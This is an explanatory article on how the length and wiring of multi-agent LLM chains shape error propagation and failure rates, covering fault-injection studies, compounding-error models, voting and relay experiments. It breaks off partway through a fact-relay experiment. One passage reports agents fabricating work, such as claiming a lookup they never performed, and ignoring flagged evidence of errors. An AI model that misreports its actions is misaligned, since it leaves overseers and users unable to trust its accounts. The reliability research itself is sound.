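# How the length and topology of agent chains shape failure rates

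## What is an agent topology, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers now often divide a job among several copies of an LLM, so that one plans the work, another looks for sources, and others write and check. Each copy has its own instructions and its own context (the text it receives before it answers), and some can use tools such as a search engine. A model set up this way, which sends its output to other models or to the user, is an agent, and a group of agents is a multi-agent system. One example is MetaGPT, which imitates a small software company. Its five agents follow a fixed workflow, and a test engineer produces the final output. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested it alongside five other systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*.

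When agents divide a task, later agents work from what earlier ones wrote, so they can inherit a mistake or miss a fact that an earlier agent left out. The system's failure rate therefore depends on the quality of each agent and on the topology, which is the pattern of who receives whose messages. Each transfer of information from one agent to the next is called a hop.

Researchers usually draw a topology as a directed graph in which each agent is a point. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a link runs from agent *j* to agent *i* when *j*'s output becomes part of *i*'s context. An agent's fan-in, or in-degree, is the number of links that arrive at it, and its out-degree is the number that leave it. When every link runs both ways, the two numbers are equal and either can be called the agent's degree.

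### Six ways to connect six agents

Suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a developer gives the job to six agents. One important detail in the source file is that the depot's power supply can charge only twelve buses at a time.

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, from planner to researcher, analyst, writer, checker and finally editor. This chain has five links and a longest path of five hops, and the editor receives a single message. If each stage sees only the previous stage's output (a strict pipeline), the charging limit must be restated correctly five times to reach the editor. The developer can also show later stages the source file again, which is called re-grounding. A fact lost at the second hop can then come back at the fourth. Re-grounding doesn't change the diagram of the agents, so two studies with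 identical diagrams may test quite different systems.

In a star, a coordinator, the hub, exchanges messages with five specialists that never message each other. Anything one specialist finds reaches another in two hops, through the hub, and the hub has five replies to combine. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement centralized in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

In a branching tree, the planner writes to two section leads. One lead briefs two writers and the other briefs one. No agent reads more than one message, but there is also no final agent to check that the three writers' sections agree.

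The developer could instead send the question about costs down one branch of two agents and the one about passengers down another, and have an editor combine the results. The editor is then a merge point. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) calls such a graph a converging DAG. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one in which no route along the links leads back to its start.

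In a fully connected group of six agents, each agent reads the output of the other five. At the opposite extreme, six agents each write a report alone, and a final step joins the reports. In Kim and colleagues' study, that step only concatenates the answers, without comparing them. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) instead uses a vote among independent agents, so the others can outvote an agent that gives a bad answer.

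| Wiring of six agents | One-way links | Longest path (hops) | Messages the last agent combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Star | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Branching tree | 5 | 2 | 1 at each of three end points |
| Two branches and a merge point | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Fully connected, one round | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| Independent workers | 0 | 0 | none; the joining step receives 6 answers |

For the star and the fully connected group, where messages can loop, the table gives the greatest distance between any two agents, but repeated rounds make the actual route longer. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by treating every call to an agent as a separate point. Three rounds of discussion among six agents become a graph of 18 points without loops, in which a claim from the first round may be restated twice before the end. The number of links also grows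 much faster with size in a fully connected group than in a chain. With 20 agents, a chain has 19 links and a fully connected group has 380.

Studies name topologies differently, so a result for "the chain" may not concern a strict pipeline. In *Counterfactual Graph*, each agent in the chain reads the answers of all agents before it, so six agents would have 15 links and the last one would read five messages. The chain in *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) is also an ordered discussion in which later agents draw on earlier messages. In *Topology Matters* (2025), the chain's links run both ways, so content can travel back up it. Huang and colleagues define a hierarchical system as a tree without loops, but their shorthand for it, A → (B ↔ C), contains a loop between B and C. One of their "flat" systems has just two agents, too few to tell a fully connected group from a star. *Know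 the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses a scheme from an earlier survey, with layered, centralized and decentralized systems plus a shared message pool that all agents can read.

### Four outcomes that can disagree

Suppose the version with the merge point correctly recommends electric buses, but the charging limit has been lost from its report. Two of the six agents relied on an outdated battery price, which did not change the recommendation. This run succeeds on task accuracy, the share of tasks with a correct final result, but fails on survival of a constraint. Its error coverage, the share of agents that assert or rely on a given false statement, is two sixths. Measuring how much accuracy the system would keep after an injected error (a false statement that experimenters insert deliberately) requires a comparison with other runs.

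Mazumder and colleagues open with such a case. One agent passes on a verified software image, another specifies a different image, and a third merges the two messages into a valid deployment file that passes every outcome check but lacks the verified image. To measure survival, they plant a unique identifier, find the deepest layer of the graph where the exact string still appears, and divide that layer's depth by the depth of the graph. A long chain that drops the string only at its last hop therefore still gets most of the score. They measure the spread of a false belief separately, and doing well on one measure does not mean doing well on the other. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 94% on survival, against 80% for GPT 4.1 mini, but more of its downstream responses adopted the planted falsehood (20.7% against 17.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant). They did not test whether tasks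 fail more often when identifiers are lost.

Xie and colleagues define error coverage as *S*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*t*), where *n* is the number of agents and *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the false statement by round *t*. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or if its conclusion would not hold without it. Mentioning the statement in order to reject it does not count.

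That last rule matters because counting reported errors as an agent's own can make errors seem to spread between agents. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, had three agents plan a trip and gave the booking agent, among other planted errors, the wrong destination. A judge model flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. The flagged share was 0.289 when the agents exchanged no messages and 0.554 under broadcasting, where each agent received the others' full output. But such a judge would also flag a planner that correctly wrote "the booking record names the wrong city". It measures *H*ₐ + *H*ₜ, where *H*ₐ is the rate of wrong values that agents assert as their own and *H*ₜ is the rate of wrong values that they only attribute to someone else. *H*ₜ tends to rise when agents see more of each other's work. When three other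 judge models measured the two rates separately, broadcasting had raised their sum by 0.20, while *H*ₐ had changed by −0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Rodrigues therefore withdrew an earlier claim of contamination. The agents in that comparison ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. With Llama-3.3-70B, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination, so some real spread is possible, though no human has yet checked the judges' labels. Still, any figure for error coverage depends on whether the judge could tell quoting an error from asserting it.

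A workflow that is more accurate than another on clean input can be less accurate once an error is injected. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia documents. On clean input, a fully connected workflow scored 38% and a workflow with feedback loops scored 34%. When the input shared by all agents contained a factual error, the scores fell to 8% and 28%, respectively. Huang and colleagues even found that planted errors improved the results of a debate system, by up to 12.1% with GPT-3.5 and up to 4.2% with GPT-4o.

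### Errors that arise and errors that researchers plant

The errors that matter to most users are the ones models make spontaneously, but Xie and colleagues point out that these are too sporadic to measure consistently. The researchers therefore put a plausible but outdated notice into the first agent's instructions and follow it from there. Engineers have long tested other software this way because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, injecting faults makes the conditions of failure controllable and repeatable.

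How often spreading errors ruin a result depends on how often errors arise and how likely each one is to reach the end. An injection experiment measures only that likelihood, because it introduces the error deliberately.

Planted errors also tend to be single false statements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces what went wrong in 95 failed runs. The largest class, 42%, was wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that the agent never performed. In 34 runs, a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure. A study that follows one false statement along one path covers only some of the ways these runs failed.

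Results depend on how and where the experimenter plants the error. Huang and colleagues either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would produce subtle mistakes, or edited its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in each one. With GPT-3.5, the two methods lowered performance by similar amounts, 11.4 and 12.1 points. With GPT-4o, rewriting the instructions lowered it by 18.2 points and editing the messages by 11.3, perhaps because the stronger model followed its bad instructions more faithfully. Placement made a larger difference in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Across three Qwen models, the newest and largest being Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a factual error in the shared input lowered performance by 16 to 27 points on average, while the same kind of error at one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. The larger drop is weak evidence about propagation, because an error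 in the shared input reaches many agents without passing between them.

### What a comparison holds fixed

Adding a link to a graph usually also adds text, computation and time. A comparison of topologies therefore has to hold something constant, and what it holds constant can determine the result.

If each link carries 200 words, the chain of six moves 1,000 words and the fully connected group moves 6,000, so a more densely connected group exposes its members to more of everything, including errors. If each sender instead divides 200 words among its recipients, the fully connected group moves 1,200 words, and each reader gets only 40 from each colleague. Each link a sender adds then weakens its other links, and Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that, in a simple uniform model with this rule, density has no effect on whether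 an error starts to multiply. Agents that broadcast the same full text to everyone are closer to the case where every link carries a fixed 200 words.

Niu and colleagues also ran six copies of grok-4.3 under the per-link rule, with two, four or five neighbours each. One agent started with a false claim, and on average 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of its neighbours adopted it, which is one third in each case. The claim spread further only because more agents read it. The fraction stayed constant because of the experiment's design. The prompts displayed how reliable each source was, two of the six agents had private sources less reliable than the false report, and the model followed the displayed numbers in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of exposure and does not estimate how readily grok-4.3 accepts false claims.

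A third convention fixes the total number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without such a limit, a team's advantage may reflect more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a single agent the whole budget *B*, or split it equally among *k* agents in a sequence, so that each gets *B*/*k*. With Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, the single agent matched or beat every team at all but the smallest budget. But their budget covers only the tokens spent on reasoning, so the messages an agent reads from other agents don't count toward it. Kim and colleagues equalized the maximum number of reasoning iterations instead, and still measured a coordination overhead of 58% for independent workers and 285% for a star, relative to a single agent.

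Yang and colleagues limited both clock time and the number of steps in a game where agents gather resources and build tools. Six GPT-5.4 agents in an ordered discussion broke the fewest coordination rules of any arrangement but also had the lowest score, 35 points against 691 for agents that never communicated. Because they waited for one another, they completed 21 steps, while the agents that never communicated completed 68. The difference in steps accounts for only part of the gap, since the discussing agents also scored about a sixth as much per step. That lower rate may partly reflect the short run, because early steps in this game yield materials worth few points.

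## How fast should failures grow with the number of steps?

Suppose that each of the six agents in the bus chain does its part correctly 95% of the time, that any mistake makes the report wrong, and that the agents make mistakes independently. The report is then correct with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. In general, if all *n* steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

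If steps fail independently, a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 chance of success, and a chain of a hundred steps at 99% has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance. For a per-step success rate *p*, the chain's chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls below one half |
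|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for any target success rate and draws an optimistic conclusion from it. Cutting a model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes its score on single questions, but the longest task it has a 50% chance of finishing becomes ten times as long.

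The law assumes that no later step undoes a mistake, that every step has the same error rate, and that mistakes are independent. If these assumptions fail, the true success rate can be much higher or much lower than *p*ⁿ.

### When later steps repair errors

Suppose that each step turns a correct result into a wrong one with probability 0.05, and a wrong result back into a correct one with probability 0.20. If *w* is the share of runs that are wrong after a given step, the share after the next step is 0.05(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w*. The share levels off at 0.20, where new errors balance repairs and 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.20*w*. Starting from a correct result, the wrong share after *n* steps is 0.20(1 − 0.75ⁿ), which is 15% after five steps, 19% after ten and 20% after fifty. Without repair, it would be 23%, 40% and 92%.

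With repair, adding steps to a long chain does almost no further harm to the final result. But the chance that a run has no error at any step is still 0.95ⁿ. Repair helps only if a temporary error does no lasting damage. An editor can correct the charging limit in a draft, but can't recall a payment that an earlier agent has sent.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, do a small calculation, and say whether the record had appeared before. In a follow-up, at about step 100, Serval replaced the count in the model's latest answer with a number ten too high. The model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs, so the repair rate was effectively zero. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it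 in all 20 runs, usually after one step. Those reminders came from a program that had the correct count, and few real workflows have such a program.

Agents often fail to repair errors even when evidence of them is available. Of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures can't be turned into a repair rate because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after agents repaired their errors.

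Newer models carry earlier errors forward too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on long data-analysis sessions. Mishandling earlier turns accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group of these failures, the model did the current turn's work correctly but started from a wrong intermediate result.

### When the error rate rises

An error rate that rises with length considerably shortens the tasks a chain can complete. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and climbs by a tenth of a percentage point at every step. The chance of success then falls below one half at step 29 rather than step 69, as it would at a constant 1%, and after 50 steps it is 17% instead of 61%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a similar model, where the chance of an error rises linearly with the number of steps already taken, so success falls roughly as exp(−*an* − *bn*²), with *a*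 and *b* constant. The squared term matters little at first, but later makes the curve drop much more steeply than *p*ⁿ.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found such a drop. They had GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models apply one simple operation many times in a single answer, without tools. In one task, the model had to replace every letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings, then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 operations, depending on the model and task.

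Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they do not specify the mechanism. The same curve would appear if a longer string made every position harder, including the first. Several curve shapes also fit their data about equally well, so the data show a faster-than-exponential drop but do not determine its formula.

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would also leave about half of the runs free of mistakes by then.

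Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all past answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which is an effect of length, while very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed near perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell even for these large models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

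Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before they answer did not show the effect, even when every past answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns also helped Gemma3-12B, which did not reason first. A chain of agents that passes on only the latest result would hide old mistakes in a similar way. However, Sinha and colleagues tested models that read their own mistakes, so their experiment doesn't show whether another agent's mistakes have the same effect.

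Self-conditioning also can't cause the first error in a run, so it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, but it can make forecasts of that chance wrong. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps that follow a correct step and on 30% of steps that follow a wrong one. Over a long run it errs on about 1.4% of all steps, and putting that average into the formula gives a 24% chance of a hundred correct steps. The real chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Forecasts of perfect runs therefore need *p* measured on steps whose history is correct.

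Different parts of the same job can also have different error rates. In the main runs of Serval's ledger experiment, with nothing planted, the model made no errors in the running count over 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the small calculations stayed near 0.4% per step. Its error rate in recognizing repeated records rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. Part of this increase came from the design, because records that repeat after 150 or 300 steps can only occur late. The model did not miss more of the repeats after 5 or 40 steps late in the run, but it mistook new records for old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

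The error rate also depends on what else the model reads. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the previously flawless count was wrong in all 20 runs. A *p* measured on short, clean prompts may therefore be far too high for an agent that reads the same task among other agents' messages.

### When errors are small and can cancel

If agents pass on a number, each may introduce a small error, and some of these errors will cancel. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The variances add, so the typical error after *n* steps is σ√*n*. A hundred steps therefore produce only ten times the typical error of one step. If *k* agents estimate each step independently and the system averages their answers, the typical error falls to σ√(*n*/*k*).

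Both square roots require deviations that are independent and average to zero. If every agent rounds down by a small amount *b*, the error after *n* steps is *nb*, and averaging the outputs of any number of such agents doesn't reduce it. Agents that run on the same model may well share such a bias.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use this model to explain differences between topologies. They ran each topology 100 times, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents updating a record over 12 steps. The record held a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9. The chain used one agent per step, and the star used four agents and a judge per step. In the fully connected group, four agents criticized each other's answers and then voted.

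The total error in the number over all 12 steps averaged 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the fully connected group and 1,184 for the star. Averaging four independent estimates should cut the chain's error by a factor of 2, which is fairly close to the observed factors of 1.7 and 1.8. But the fully connected group and the star also made several times as many model calls, and a judge or a vote can discard a bad answer instead of averaging it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

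Parks and Alharthi also tried to predict the results from the graph alone, before running any agents. They built a matrix that adds up the direct and indirect routes by which one agent can influence another, giving longer routes less weight. The matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, indicates how far a disturbance can build up as it circulates. The chain had the largest error, even though its spectral radius of 1, compared with 10 for the other two, suggested that it would be the most stable. A chain has no loops in which an error can circulate, but each agent adds a new error, which the spectral radius doesn't measure.

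The paper proposes a corrected measure that multiplies the spectral radius by a factor for averaging, and reports that it puts the topologies in the right order. Its formula doesn't support this, because it still ranks the chain as the safest. With four agents per step, the factor is at least one half, so the corrected value is 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the others. The square-root model gets the order right without using the spectral radius.

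Another property of the matrix, its condition number, did better. It measures how unevenly a matrix can amplify different small changes, and it was 10 for the chain, 13 for the fully connected group and 29 for the star. When Parks and Alharthi changed the starting number by 15, the final number changed by 238, 247 and 444 on average, which puts the topologies in the same order. Three topologies can be ranked in only six ways, though, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The changes are also too large for the square-root model, in which a disturbance doesn't grow as agents apply the task's rule, so a change of 15 should stay at 15 or less. Either that assumption is wrong for this task or most of the chain's change of 238 is ordinary variation between runs.

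### Do agents have a half-life?

A constant error rate can also be defined over time instead of steps. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that has succeeded so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people needed for each. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fits the results reasonably well.

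If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

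In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with an extra parameter *k*, which is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

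However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 10% risk of failure at every step. The average success rate on the first step is 95%, so *p*ⁿ predicts 60% success after ten steps and 8% after fifty. The true rates are 67% and just over 50%, because the easy tasks always succeed. The hazard seems to fall with length, although it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

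Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, and proposes a test using repeated runs. If a task has a constant hazard λ, one run of length *t* succeeds with probability e^(−λ*t*). Two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λ*t*), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The task on which one run has the same chance of success as the two runs together is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

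The test gave no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the equivalent task was clearly less than twice as long, so the hazard seems to rise. The results from the second release are less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test the same way showed a rise, but none of ten models did when the analysis kept only tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

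The test assumes that long tasks are not inherently riskier per minute than short ones, which the data can't confirm. A rising hazard might mean that errors build up during a run, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Telling these apart would require running agents on the same task cut to several lengths. The half-life is also measured in minutes of human work rather than hops, so a developer couldn't use even a reliable one to decide how many agents to put in a chain.

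### When is *p*ⁿ a fair forecast?

The formula works best when one wrong step ruins the result, no later step can repair it, and *p* comes from steps like those the system will face. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) chose a task that meets the first condition. They had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 digest, a fixed-length code derived from a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next, and one wrong digit makes the digest wrong.

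If each call succeeds 99% of the time, *p*ⁿ predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint. If all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the error rate is about 0.8% per call. The true figure probably lies in between, because some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, so the risk was not spread evenly over the run. Much also depended on whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in context, since the same model usually failed early without it.

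In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the formula to plan a system before they built it. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would be expected to make about a thousand mistakes, and its chance of making none would be practically zero.

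Each move went to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system is a chain of more than a million hops in which every agent receives the instructions again. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *k* is the required lead. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the error rate per move drops to about one in a billion, and the whole run should succeed 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

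Meyerson and colleagues estimated *p* on a random sample of moves, used the estimate to choose *k* = 3, and then solved the entire puzzle without an error. This is consistent with *p*ⁿ, because voting raised *p* so close to 1 that *p*ⁿ stayed high even over a million steps.

Voting works only if repeated answers don't share mistakes. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because their errors tended to be correlated. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

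The same method did not work reliably on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave the model one move per call and used the same voting rule. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces per side (224 moves), in none with 15 (255 moves), and in 96% of runs with 16 (288 moves). No formula that depends only on the number of steps can produce that pattern.

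The cause was a few hard moves on which the model gave a wrong answer more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. An average *p* hides such moves. If a model makes 254 moves perfectly and gets the remaining one right only 10% of the time, its average is 99.6% and *p*ⁿ predicts success in 41% of runs, when the real figure is 10%. Uneven difficulty within a task makes the forecast too optimistic, while a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes it too pessimistic. A developer can avoid the first error by measuring each stage separately and multiplying the success rates.

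Pushkin and Abbé got past the hard moves by giving the model more context. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves at a time from the current position and from the one before it, and the system combined the overlapping plans. GPT-5.2 then solved the version with 15 pieces per side every time. The older o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces rose from 0 to 76%. Different models got stuck on largely different moves, so a second model might catch some errors that repeated votes from the first would miss.

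## What is lost when a message is passed from model to model?

An agent in a chain can make a mistake in its own work, and it can also drop or alter something it received. Researchers isolate the second problem with pure relays, in which each model only restates a message for the next one. If the six agents in the bus example only restated the source file, any change to the charging limit would come from the handoffs.

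### Telephone games with older models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, pass 20 texts through chains of 50 steps. Each agent saw only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity at every step. The design comes from psychology, where experimenters have had people pass stories along a line since the 1930s.

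To test whether texts that start out different end up alike, they fitted a line for each model, instruction and property that predicts the final value from the initial one: final = *I* + *s* × initial. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach the value *I*/(1 − *s*). They call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.5, which puts the attractor at 600 characters. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 800 after one chain and 700 after the next, while a text of 200 characters grows to 400 and then 500.

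Every combination had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while length drifted down with some models and up with others. The attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it, so drift depended on how much freedom the instruction gave the model. Toxicity and length are properties of style, though, and a report could keep its length and tone but still lose the charging limit.

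In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how facts changed as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news article was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, the text described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it.

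A judge model split each text into single claims and checked them against the original. News articles lost accuracy about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French, with either model. When the two models shared a translation route through both languages, only 6% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, or 30 translations.

Some of that loss probably reflects how poorly small models handle Thai, but chains that only rephrased English lost facts too. When Mohamed and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, close to zero, a chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt also preserved more of the original, though the researchers call distortion unavoidable.

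### Twelve facts over six hops

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran a similar test with a much stronger model and counted individual facts. A program built each brief about a software migration, an incident or a delivery operation. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline or a forbidden action. The first agent received the brief, and each later agent saw only the previous message. Over six hops, each agent had to reissue the complete handoff in the same format.

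Zeng compared five formats. One was JSON, a common notation for structured data, with six fixed headings: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions.

| Format | How the charging limit might look | Facts the weak relay lost between hops 1 and 6 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | The depot can only charge twelve buses at once. | 21.8 |
| Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly | The depot can charge 12 buses at a time. | 14.5 |
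| JSON with fixed headings | "constraints": "at most 12 buses charging at once" | 4.7 |
| Triples of subject, relation and object | depot / can charge at once / 12 buses | 20.7 |
| Lines with a label and a value | max_buses_charging: 12 | 14.2 |

The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters, in a compressed version that runs on a single consumer graphics card. To grade each message from either relay, DeepSeek answered twelve questions using only that message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Because the same model read every message, a lower score for the weak relay can't be due to a weaker reader.

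After six hops, the strong relay's messages retained at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. The lowest score, for labelled lines, amounts to about one missing fact in every three briefs. Almost all of that loss occurred at the first hop, when the model converted the brief into the new format, and the score then stayed flat. If facts were instead lost at a constant rate that matched the result at hop six, only 76% would survive 60 hops. The flat curve suggests that far more would survive, although Zeng did not run chains that long.

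Only free prose continued to drift after the first hop, losing just 0.4 points by the sixth. When the prompt included one extra sentence telling this model to be exact, its prose retained every fact without a structured format. Those messages used 143 tokens each, compared with 194 for JSON.

Zeng also had each agent explain which item was most urgent before restating the brief. This made messages 24% to 53% longer, but any effect on the share of surviving facts was below two percentage points. A partial repeat with a second strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, used exact text matching instead of a grader. It showed the same pattern, in which labelled lines lost facts early, free prose lost them slowly and JSON lost almost none.

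The weak relay ended with 61% to 82% of the twelve facts, losing two to five of them. Only 1% of its JSON messages were invalid, so a program that checks whether a message is well formed would have missed nearly all of these losses.

### Why JSON starts badly and ends well

The first agent can lose facts when it converts the brief into a given format, and each later agent can lose more when it restates the result. The weak model had trouble writing strict formats. After one hop, it had kept 96% of the facts in prose with the instruction to be exact, 80% in JSON and 77% in labelled lines.

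After the first hop, JSON lost the least. It fell to 75%, while the exact prose fell to 82% and the triples fell from 82% to 61%. This moved JSON from fourth place to second. (By exact text matching, it moved from third to second.) Of the facts that were correct after the first hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats. This is equivalent to losing about 1% of facts per hop in JSON and 3% to 6% in the others.

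Zeng suggests that fixed headings help because each fact returns to the same place at every hop. The labelled lines, whose labels the model had to make up, lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but then drifted three times as much. Structure alone evidently doesn't prevent drift. However, JSON was the only format with fixed headings, and models have seen a great deal of it in training, so familiarity could also explain its advantage.

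If both trends continued, JSON would overtake the exact prose around the ninth or tenth hop. Zeng also expects good results from a chain in which a strong model writes the JSON and weaker ones pass it on. Neither prediction has been tested yet. The two relay models also differ in size, age and developer, and Zeng tested no models between them, so the results don't show how capable a model must be before the format stops mattering.

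### A wrong name survives as well as the right one

A relay that copies well should also copy mistakes well. To test this, Zeng let the weak relay run for three hops, then replaced the name of a task's owner with another plausible name, such as "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". One copy of the chain then continued with the true name and another with the false one. This was possible in only 164 of 200 chains, because the true name had already disappeared from the rest.

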